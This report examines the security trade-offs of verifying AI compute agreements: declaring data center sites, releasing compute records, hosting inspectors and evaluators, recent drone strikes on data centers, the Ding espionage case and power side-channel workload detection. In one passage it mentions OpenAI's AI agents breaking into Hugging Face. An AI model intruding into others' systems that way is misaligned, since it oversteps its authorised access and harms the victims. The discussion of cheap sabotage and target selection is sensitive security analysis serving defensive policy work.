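# Security risks of opening AI data centers and compute records to outsiders

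## What would be opened to outsiders, and what needs protecting?

An AI data center is a building full of specialised chips, called accelerators, that a developer uses to train AI models and run them for customers. A developer or government that says it is slowing AI development can make the claim believable by declaring where its data centers are, releasing records of what the chips did, or letting inspectors in. Arms-control specialists call this kind of checking verification. But access that reassures a competitor could also help that competitor copy a model, learn how the developer made it, or damage the machines.

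A developer that claims to have cut its frontier training, the long computations that produce the most capable models, may want a rival to believe it. The rival has good reason to hesitate, because if it slows down in return and the claim is false, it has lost ground for nothing. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare such situations to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory, in which two parties would both gain by cooperating but neither can rely on the other to do so. They call the inspected party, which has to demonstrate its compliance, the "prover" and the inspecting party the "verifier".

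A hypothetical site holds 100,000 accelerators and draws about 150 megawatts (MW), or 1.5 kilowatts per accelerator including cooling and networking. Its owner has promised to halve its training compute, the total amount of calculation used for training. Running day and night, the site provides 876 million accelerator-hours a year. Training used 600 million of them last year, so the promise allows 300 million this year. The owner will probably use the freed chips to serve customers rather than switch them off, so the site will draw about as much power as before and look the same from outside.

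So the rival needs to know how the hours divide between training and everything else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the proof as bookkeeping. The owner keeps a register of what its chips did, the inspecting party checks it, and the owner argues that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. At the example site, the owner would have to account for 576 million hours spent on something other than training.

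### Five kinds of opening

The owner could open up in five ways, which run roughly from the least intrusive to the most:

1. Declaring sites. The owner states where its data centers are, how many chips each one holds and how much power each can draw. A declaration leaves open what the chips are doing, but the other checks depend on it. Otherwise the owner could halve training at the example site and move the work to a building nobody has heard of.
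2. Releasing compute records. These range from a yearly total to logs of single jobs. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the inspecting party could also rerun part of the declared work, in a data center that both sides trust.
3. A short visit. Inspectors count the chips, compare the count with the declaration and perhaps interview staff. States could start on this at once, in Scher and Thiergart's view, whereas most of the other methods they survey need years of research first.
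4. Resident inspectors or evaluators. Outsiders work inside the company for weeks or months, with desks, company computers and access to some of its internal systems.
5. Monitoring devices left in place. The simplest are cameras that show whether declared chips leave the building. More ambitious designs include network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable for later checking, and secure processors beside each chip that can save snapshots of its memory.

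The order is only rough, since a camera over a loading dock reveals less than a resident evaluator who reads source code. Devices come last because they run continuously and the more capable ones handle the data itself.

OpenAI has already hosted something like a short visit. After its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated on OpenAI's premises. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in all. The researchers had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they rated the agents' judgment well below that of human researchers. They were investigating one incident at a company that had invited them. Inspectors with six days to check a year of work on 100,000 accelerators could only take samples.

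### What needs protecting

An inspected party has at least five things to guard:

- Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them has the model. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, concentrated on weights in its study of AI security because they embody everything that went into training, at a reported cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief then needs only the computers to run the model and a knowledge of its architecture, the structure that the developer fixes before training begins. The weights themselves may reveal the architecture.
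- Training methods, including the architecture, the algorithms and the choice of data. RAND points out that an architecture is a far smaller piece of information than the weights, that many more employees have to know it, and that it can leave the building in an engineer's head. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, adds that an algorithmic secret can be as short as a couple of lines of code.
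- Customer data. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work, in which case the halls that an inspector walks through may also hold state secrets.
- Building and network layout. This is worth little to someone who wants to copy a model and a good deal to someone who wants to stop one from running.
- Total capacity and schedule, meaning how much compute the developer has and when its next large training run will finish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names compute and training information as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive.

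The last item causes the most trouble for the example site. A promise to halve training compute concerns both capacity and its use, so the owner cannot prove that it kept the promise without revealing something about both.

A hostile outsider could use access for theft, espionage or sabotage. Theft means taking something usable, above all the model weights. Espionage means learning things, such as methods, plans or the names of customers. Sabotage means damaging the machines or secretly corrupting the models. These threats need different precautions. Weights run to terabytes, which in RAND's view makes unauthorised copying easier to notice. Closely monitoring outgoing traffic therefore helps a lot against theft, but it doesn't stop espionage by a visitor who remembers a diagram.

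Thiergart warns that theft can also aid sabotage, because attackers can use stolen methods to plan it better. She expects the incentive to sabotage to rise steeply if two countries draw level just as AI systems take over much of AI research, because a country set back by weeks or months might then never catch up. This is a forecast, but it weakens the common reassurance that a rival has no reason to attack once it has caught up.

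RAND's 2024 study also introduced the scale that people in the field use to describe how well a developer guards its weights. Its five security levels are ordered by the strength of the attacker that the defences should withstand. Level 1 defences should stop amateurs, and level 2 defences should stop professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 covers criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, level 4 covers the ordinary operations of leading state hacking services, and level 5 covers those same services when the target is a top priority. RAND judged at the time that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that the missing measures might take about five years to build.

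Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on level 5, guessed informally in May 2025 that most frontier developers were between levels 2 and 3, with a few starting on level 4. That estimate is now a year and a half old. If it still holds, a determined state may already have other ways in, so an inspection would add less danger than it seems to. But a developer at level 3 is also poorly placed to host inspectors trained by a leading intelligence service. RAND advised reducing the number of people with access to the weights. Inspections need not conflict with that advice, because most work with a model, including most testing, does not require anyone to read out the weights.

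### Who the outsiders are

A rival state is the most dangerous outsider to admit, because it has a use for whatever it learns and has intelligence services to exploit the information. It is also the outsider that the owner of the example site most needs to convince.

An international body is, in theory, safer to admit because it has no model of its own to improve. But its inspectors are citizens of member states and it reports to those states, so the owner has to consider who else will receive the information.

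Private evaluators have the least motive to steal or break anything, and the risks they bring are mostly indirect. An evaluator that works for several developers could unintentionally carry one company's ideas to another, and attackers could target its computers as well as the developers'. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and attackers later probed its publicly reachable systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. A foreign government may also not believe private evaluators, particularly if the inspected party chose them and can edit what they publish.

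### What a rival knows already

When an owner reveals information, the loss that counts is what its rivals could not have learned by other means. Harack and colleagues say that states can broadly follow each other's activities, such as investment in chips and power supply, through satellite images and intelligence work, without any cooperation. But other states have no reliable way to find out what the chips compute.

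This suggests that declaring the example site's location and size (150 MW) would probably reveal little, because a site that large is hard to hide. A yearly total of training hours would reveal more, and a log of every job would reveal more still. But the rival's question is about training hours, so the records that would answer it are also the ones that would reveal the most new information.

Access that shows compliance can also reveal weaknesses, a problem researchers call the transparency-security trade-off. Harack and colleagues describe it as the central political challenge for some of the agreements they study, and the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have modeled it formally for arms control in general. Arms-control treaties reduce the problem through managed access, which lets the inspected party shield unrelated secrets as long as inspectors can still determine whether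 it is complying.

### What access exists today

The outsiders who now work inside frontier AI companies are all private evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards existed at the time for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

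Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators get less access, and those on the lowest of three tiers need approval before they publish. The same story says that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over publication to protect their trade secrets. Withholding model architecture fits RAND's point about secrets that people can carry out in their heads.

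OpenAI followed on 16 November with embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors may see model checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. On paper this goes further than Anthropic's terms, since source code would normally reveal a model's architecture, but OpenAI's terms are tighter in other respects. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay, and Mother Jones reports that Transluce can reach only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Apollo has four months, but OpenAI may withhold information from it for security or intellectual property reasons. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*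 lists a secure on-site environment, conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of what Altman pledged. Many safety researchers took the same view in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). To a security officer, the same restrictions look like sensible precautions. For instance, METR's access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run includes sampling from checkpoints, which means putting questions to a saved model, and OpenAI can allow this without handing over a copy.

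OpenAI's four assignments concern how models behave and whether safeguards work, and none involves counting training compute. An evaluator could do this work perfectly and still not know whether the owner of the example site had halved its training. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) do include compute allocation in the non-public information that auditors should receive. They also grade audits on four levels of assurance. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the top level, which a suspicious government would presumably want, but Brundage and colleagues think no one can yet achieve either of the top two levels.

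Public authorities have some powers too. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself or through experts it appoints. This access can extend to source code. The Act set August 2026 as the start of enforcement. In the United States, Illinois has an audit law. These laws let governments supervise companies that do business on their territory, but a rival government would still have to trust the supervising authority's account of the result.

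No rival state is publicly known to have inspected a frontier data center. Harack and colleagues judge that an agreement to regulate data center computations would be unverifiable if states adopted it today, but verifiable after about five years of serious effort.

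## Does disclosing a data center's location make it easier to attack?

Data centers are now military targets. Amazon said Iranian drones hit two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) on 1 March 2026, and another drone landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it (Fortune, *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026). The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE cloud region. According to the Uptime Institute, an industry body, this was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports outages in banking and payments.

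Iran could locate Amazon's data centers without any agreement requiring Amazon to declare them, because a data center stays in the same place for years and builders, neighbours and satellites can see it. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* describes the drones as part of a much wider barrage against Gulf states, so careful target selection may explain only some of the damage. But Iran said it had aimed at Amazon. Its state media gave the Bahrain site's support for the US military as the reason, according to Torre News' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026). If that is true, Iran cared about the work it believed the site was doing.

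A month later, in a video of 3 April, an officer of Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened an AI site by name, promising to destroy Stargate UAE, the campus that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi, if the United States attacked Iranian power plants. The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) describes the video as moving from a blurred satellite view of the site to sharp night footage. International Business Times UK's *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) quotes an on-screen boast that nothing stays hidden from Iran, "though hidden by Google". The campus may have been hard to find on ordinary online maps, but the partners had launched it publicly in May 2025, with a planned capacity of one gigawatt, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026). Small Wars Journal's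 *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) took the threat seriously because Iran had already struck commercial data centers.

In October the attacks reached machines used to train AI models. On 8 October a Ukrainian drone started a fire at the Sasovo data center of Yandex, Russia's largest technology and AI company, and operations there stopped. Sasovo housed two of the three supercomputers on which Yandex develops its AI models, according to Reuters reporting in Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. President Zelensky did not explicitly claim the strike but said Ukraine was responding "in mirror-like fashion" to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers. Drones hit two more Yandex sites, at Kaluga and Vladimir, within the next three days.

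Much about Sasovo was already public. Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* notes that Yandex called the site its largest data center and that in 2022 the regional governor described its tens of thousands of servers. On the day of the first strike, an unidentified social media user listed the towns where all five of Yandex's large data centers stand, including Kaluga and Vladimir, according to 24 Chasa's *Дронове поразиха център за данни на руската компания „Яндекс“* (2026). The user complained that Ukraine had hit only one of them, which gave Russia time to move air defences to the rest. Yandex later removed its data centers in four regions from its own online maps, according to Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*.

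At first it was unclear whether Ukraine had meant to hit the Sasovo data center, because it stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies the Russian arms industry. Given the strikes on Kaluga and Vladimir, the attack was more likely part of a campaign against Yandex. Even so, the shared grounds gave an attacker two reasons to strike the same site. Harack and colleagues recommend that states wanting verifiable agreements keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites.

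None of these attackers relied on an official declaration, but secrecy may still protect a data center. Armies strike the sites they know about, so a data center that stayed hidden would never appear in the news as a target. All the sites in these cases belonged to large companies that had little reason to hide them before the wars began.

### What outsiders can already see

How much a declaration reveals depends mostly on the size of the site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how large a data center can be before outsiders are likely to notice it. The paper measures size in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

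Their threshold comes from cooling. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and 10,000 H100-equivalents produce about 10 MW of it. The chips fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but the building needs a row of cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A small building with that much cooling equipment therefore looks odd from above. At smaller sizes the equipment becomes ordinary:

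| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling visible from outside | Chance of detection if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | High |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Fairly high |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Low |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | Very low |

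The evidence for the 10 MW threshold is thin. It comes mainly from one program that looks for data centers in satellite images. The program found every test site above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. An owner can also deliberately hide a site above 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000.

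Electricity use also reveals large sites. A data center draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. Only an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide use more than 10 MW, whereas millions of customers use about 0.1 MW. To use this method, a foreign state would need the power company's records or a spy who could get them.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has used building permits, company documents and satellite images to locate large AI data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the sites it found hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although Epoch could name the owners of 15.7 million chips, or 78%. Epoch looked only for the largest sites, so a more thorough search would find more. Still, for most of the chips, Epoch knows the owner but not the building, and a complete declaration would reveal those buildings.

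At 150 MW, the example site is fifteen times the threshold, so its owner should assume that every serious rival has the address. But if a company also runs forty 1 MW sites and declares them all, a rival might learn forty addresses that it would otherwise have struggled to find.

An honest and complete list of sites also lets a rival rule out hidden ones. Without such a list, an attacker who wants to stop a whole training program has to worry that the developer has spare capacity somewhere else. The owner can't protect itself by leaving sites out, because the inspecting party needs a complete list too.

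### What a declaration could add

The US government faced a similar problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when federal agencies took maps and images offline in case terrorists used them. Two agencies that produce maps asked RAND whether such information helped attackers. *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004) summarises the resulting study, *Mapping the Risks*. RAND searched more than 5,000 federal websites and picked out the 629 datasets that seemed most likely to describe critical sites. It then assessed whether each would be useful to an attacker and whether the attacker could get the same information elsewhere.

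RAND's *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004) reports that fewer than 6% of 629 federal datasets (at most 37) looked useful to attackers, and fewer than 1% (at most six) looked both useful and unique. It found none that an attack would have depended on. It also examined more than 300 sources outside the federal government, including universities, companies and foreign providers, and found that they offered similar information.

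The percentages don't apply to AI data centers. A terrorist who can't learn enough about one bridge can choose another, but a state that wants to stop a particular developer has only a few possible targets. States also have satellites and spies, so they will learn less from a declaration. And the RAND study covered general maps, whereas a declaration would be specifically about the sites that matter.

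The two questions are still useful, and so is the distinction that Baker and colleagues draw between choosing a target and planning an attack. They found that information for choosing a target was plentiful, while details such as control rooms, weak points and current security practices were scarce. For the example site, the results might look like this:

- Address, outline and total power. These help an attacker choose a target, but a rival probably has them already, so declaring them adds little.
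- Which building does the important work. If the site has six halls and one of them does all the frontier training, an attacker would like to know which. Satellite images won't reliably show this. This would be a real addition unless the developer has already boasted about it, as AI companies sometimes do.
- Internal layout, including the routes of power and cooling. This helps in planning an attack and is hard to get from outside. An inspecting party that only wants to count chips has little need for a full plan.
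- Parts that are hard to replace, along with the spares in stock and the delivery times. An attacker could use this to choose the damage that would last longest. None of it helps to show how many hours the chips spent on training.

The last two items are dangerous and mostly unnecessary, so an agreement could leave them out. The second item is harder to leave out, because a rival may want to know which halls are used for the remaining training.

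Replacement parts matter because an attacker may be able to disable a data center cheaply. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) puts the cost of disabling a $2 billion facility for more than six months at $20,000 to $30,000. Harris and Harris founded Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. In November 2024, the firm sent a team to a large American data center with former special forces operators. The figures come from conversations in which one operator said that destroying a key component could cost less than $20,000, and the site's head of security thought that getting back online would take at least six months and perhaps a year.

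Harris and Harris redacted the method, for good reason, so the claim rests on unnamed people's judgment about one site, and nobody outside has publicly checked it. They also say that simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack, so the estimate may describe a gap that some owners have since closed. TIME reports a separate case from the same investigation, in which an attack on one component would have taken a data center offline for months if it had succeeded. Harris and Harris gave no details that would let an outsider confirm that case either.

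The redaction also hides the fact that matters most here, which is whether an attacker could find the weak component from outside. The operators identified it while touring the building. If a satellite image shows the same component at every large data center, a declaration adds nothing to the danger. If finding it takes a floor plan, the floor plan is among the most sensitive things an owner could hand over. (Sabotage by someone admitted to the site is a separate danger.)

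The claim that repairs would take a long time is easier to believe. Harris and Harris say that many critical components are back-ordered for years, and that some come mainly or only from China, which could delay deliveries to a rival. Yandex may now have a similar problem. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) summarises an investigation by the Russian-language outlet T-invariant, which reported that soot spread the damage far beyond the fires. According to the investigation, cleaning the servers could take half a year, and replacing the damaged Nvidia chips under sanctions could take years. UA.News is a Ukrainian outlet reporting on damage to an enemy, so its headline that Russian AI has lost years deserves some caution. After the first two strikes, Yandex could not say whether the equipment at Sasovo was repairable.

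### The complaint about Open Skies

Governments have already argued about whether agreeing to outside observation helps an enemy pick targets. The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's entire territory. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020), the treaty limited camera resolution to 30 centimetres, officials of the observed country joined each flight, and that country had 72 hours' notice of the observers' arrival, enough time to suspend sensitive activities.

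In 2016 Vincent Stewart, then head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that Russia's flights over the United States under the Open Skies Treaty gave it "incredible foundational intelligence" on American infrastructure, bases and ports. Defense News' *Pentagon official decries Russian flights over US* (2016) reports that he was particularly worried about new digital cameras and what Russia could do with the images afterwards. In 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that the United States would leave the treaty, alleging that Russia appeared to be using the flights to help target critical infrastructure with precision weapons.

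But the same administration also argued that the treaty was obsolete because anyone could now download commercial satellite images. *Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports that critics asked how Russia could be getting irreplaceable pictures from an obsolete source. Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, a former head of the US Navy's strategic missile programs, had told Congress in 2016 that the flights were "of only incremental value" to Russia. Lawfare's *The U.S. Will Exit the Open Skies Treaty and It's Unclear Why* found little detailed public evidence for the allegation, and a senior State Department official said he was not free to explain it.

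Still, a former US official told Reif and Bugos that the United States and its allies had used the flights to photograph Russian infrastructure, such as rail lines, that a satellite has trouble capturing in a single pass. Russia could presumably have gained something similar over America. The flights probably gave Russia a little information it did not already have, but apparently nobody has shown publicly that this made an attack easier.

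The United States also benefited from the Russian flights. Alexandra Bell, a former US arms-control official, argued that they showed Washington which American infrastructure Russia was interested in. Russia's satellites don't reveal this to Washington, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Russia Uses Open Skies Treaty to Identify Bombing Targets, U.S. Tells NATO*. An AI developer could similarly learn about an inspecting party's intentions if its inspectors keep asking about the electrical substation when the agreement concerns training hours.

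The United States cited a small and unproven loss of security as one of its reasons for leaving the Open Skies Treaty, even though it flew over Russia about three times as often as Russia flew over it. An AI agreement could face the same political objection even if its declarations contained only what a commercial satellite could see.

### Can vulnerability keep the peace?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that exposure to attack can also prevent a dangerous race. A state that sees a rival about to gain lasting dominance through AI has a strong reason to sabotage the project, first by cyberattack and in the extreme case by bombing the data centers. If every state knows that its own projects are vulnerable, none of them gains by bidding for dominance. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction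 of the nuclear age. If this argument is right, hiding or fortifying data centers could make the world less stable, because a rival that feared losing its chance to intervene might strike early.

Harris and Harris also want deterrence, but they want to deter the attack itself. They accept that no data center can be impenetrable, and they recommend enough protection that a successful attacker would leave traces. The victim could then identify the attacker and credibly threaten to retaliate. This approach would work less well if everyone's data centers were easy to disable, because an attack that is easy to carry out may also be easy to deny.

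The events of 2026 mostly count against relying on mutual vulnerability to protect data centers. Russia and Ukraine could both hit each other's data centers, and both did. Zelensky described the Ukrainian strikes as a response in kind to a month of Russian ones. However, the two countries were already fighting a full-scale war, so they had far less to lose from escalation than two countries at peace, and neither was trying to stop a bid for AI dominance.

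Iran's threat against Stargate UAE shows a different weakness in the argument. Iran made the threat over its own power plants, which had nothing to do with how fast OpenAI was training models. A data center exposed to a rival worried about AI is equally exposed to anyone else with a drone and a reason to attack, so its owner can't limit the vulnerability to the one purpose that might be useful.

Disclosure could also lower the risk of attack by reducing the motive. A rival that can confirm that the example site has halved its training has less reason to bomb it than one that suspects the site of secretly speeding up. If Thiergart's forecast about sabotage is right, this reassurance would matter most when the race is close. But it only works on rivals who care about the race and believe the declaration. If they don't believe it, the declaration would reveal the site's address without reducing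 their motive to attack.

### Monitoring chips at undisclosed locations

In principle, an owner could let a rival monitor its chips without telling it where they are. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme for checking computations that combines special monitoring hardware in the data centers with a separate data center that both sides have verified and trust. The trusted center could check information from the monitored chips and release only agreed results. The rival would not need the chips' address for much of this checking.

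Keeping its location secret would do almost nothing to protect the example site, which is too large to hide, but secrecy would be more useful to the owner of forty small sites. Harack and colleagues start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency. Monitoring would then have to cover small sites too, where keeping the address secret is worthwhile.

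But secret addresses make cheating harder to detect. Suppose a satellite spots an unexplained 12 MW building. A rival with a list of declared sites can check whether the building is on it. Without a list, the rival can't tell a monitored site from an illegal one, and the owner can claim the building is a monitored site whose address is secret. The owner could show a trusted intermediary the address, but each challenge would then reduce the owner's secrecy, and a rival could issue challenges just to learn addresses.

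The monitoring hardware also needs protection from the owner, who can tamper with the devices or feed them false signals. Inspectors who don't know where the building is can't visit to check. The regime that Koopmanschap and Barten treat as technically sufficient starts with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips. Hiding the location gives up that access, which inspectors will need until someone builds devices that both sides trust without a visit. Until then, inspectors could perhaps travel to the site without being told where it is, but they would have to trust the owner to take them to the right building.

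## What could a rival learn from compute records?

A rival needs compute records to find out what the chips' owner did with them, even if it already knows where the chips are.

Companies already keep most of these compute records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power. Providers log each customer's hardware and hours for billing, and they track power and network load to keep the machines working. Some also record how hard each chip is working. By design, they don't usually look at a customer's code or data. Google and Alibaba have publicly released some of their usage data. So when a developer rents its chips, another company already holds many of the records a rival would want, though this doesn't justify sharing them with the rival.

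The table below lists records roughly from least to most detailed. It draws on Heim and colleagues and on Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), an essay about a possible US-China agreement to declare large training runs.

| Record | What it helps to prove | What else a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly compute total | Training stayed within the promised limit, if the total is true | The rough scale of the year's work |
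| Chip inventory | The most that the owner could have computed | Capacity, recent purchases, how fast the owner could speed up again |
| Monthly use | When training rose and fell | The size and timing of large runs |
| Cluster wiring | Which chips could have worked together | Network design and bottlenecks |
| Outage history | Hours that the owner calls lost really were lost | Reliability, repair times, parts that often fail |
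| Power readings | Whether chips were busy and, in fine detail, whether they were training | Timing and perhaps the structure of a model |
| Job logs | How many hours went to each job | Every run and experiment, and possibly customers and military work |
| Network traffic | What the chips were doing together | How the developer splits a model across chips, and possibly parts of the model itself |

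Inspectors can't rely on the yearly total in the first row alone, because the owner reported it. They have to check it against more detailed records, and each check takes them further down the table.

### The size of a training run

Suppose the example site spends 90 days on one training run that uses all 100,000 accelerators. Each accelerator can in theory perform 10¹⁵ operations (single multiplications or additions) a second, and in practice it achieves 40% of that, a share called utilization. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the run takes:

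100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

A rival could estimate the total compute used in a training run from a job log that never mentions the model, as long as the log gives the job's start and end times and the number of chips. It could get the chips' speed from the chip inventory and, if it trains models itself, guess their utilization. Heim and colleagues calculated that 10²⁶ operations would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips 90 days at 34% utilization. If each chip's speed is rounded to 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same run comes to 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Such estimates can easily be off by a factor of one and a half, but a rival could still use them to judge whether the next model is several times bigger than the last.

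The 90-day run uses 216 million accelerator-hours, or 72% of the 300 million that the owner promised not to exceed. If the owner releases only a broad range for its yearly total, such as "between 200 and 300 million training hours", the rival learns that the owner kept its promise and that no single run at the site that year exceeded about 4.3 × 10²⁶ operations. The rival can't tell whether the hours went into one large run or fifty small ones, or when a new model will be ready.

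Monthly totals can still reveal a large training run. The site has 72 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month. The big run would fill three months in a row, and if the owner used its full allowance, the other nine would average about 9 million accelerator-hours of training each. Anyone who saw the twelve figures could estimate the size of the run and roughly when it began and ended. A monthly total hides a job only if the site does plenty of similar work that month, and a frontier training run can occupy a whole site.

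A job log would also show the smaller jobs, including failed runs and bursts of short experiments. A competitor could learn from the failed runs what not to try, and from the bursts that a new method may be on the way. The log would also cover the 576 million hours of other work, much of it for customers. Removing the customers' names might not hide their identities. If one unnamed customer reserves the same 2,000 chips every day and doubles its use before each naval exercise, a rival can guess who it is. Signs of a military customer in the log could also make the building a target, as Iran's strike on Amazon's Bahrain site suggests.

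### Wiring, outages and the Ding case

A wiring diagram helps inspectors estimate how large a hidden run could have been, because two groups of chips that can't communicate quickly are unlikely to have worked on the same large job. But it also shows a competitor how the developer connects tens of thousands of chips and where the network gets congested.

Compute accounting also has to cover outages. If the owner of the example site says it lost 5% of its hours to breakdowns, that is 44 million accelerator-hours, enough for a run of about 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors would want evidence that the chips were really out of action. A full outage history would provide it, but would also show which parts fail and how long repairs take. Daley adds that outage patterns from many sites could show how reliable a whole country's computing is.

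A theft from Google suggests that some of this detail is worth stealing. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal account. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the pages described Google's AI chips, the software that lets them communicate, the software that combines thousands of them into one supercomputer, and a custom network card. By early 2023, while still at Google, Ding was setting up his own AI company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document from Ding's company about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

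A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stand. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives his sentence as 12 months minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, and in October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Ding, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements have nothing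 to do with stolen secrets.

The case doesn't show that the files would have let anyone rebuild Google's system. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell them. Ding took design documents, which are far more detailed than a list of jobs and hours. So the case is a good reason to be careful with wiring diagrams and descriptions of how a cluster schedules its work, but it is little evidence that disclosing a yearly compute total is dangerous.

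### What power readings reveal

A chip's power draw rises and falls with the calculations it performs. This makes power draw a side channel, an unintended signal that reveals what a machine is doing. Several recent studies have measured how much it reveals, mostly to help inspectors.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip ran 17 openly available AI models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their program learned to distinguish training, inference (the ordinary use of a finished model) and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the model's weights, which doesn't happen during inference. The probe took 10 million readings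 a second, but the program worked almost as well with 1/256 as many.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitor that was built only from recordings of permitted work, with no examples of training, and raised an alarm at anything unfamiliar. On one H200, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The model was tiny by today's standards, with 168 million parameters. The method also needs a complete and accurate recording of permitted work, and the owner has a motive to tamper with it.

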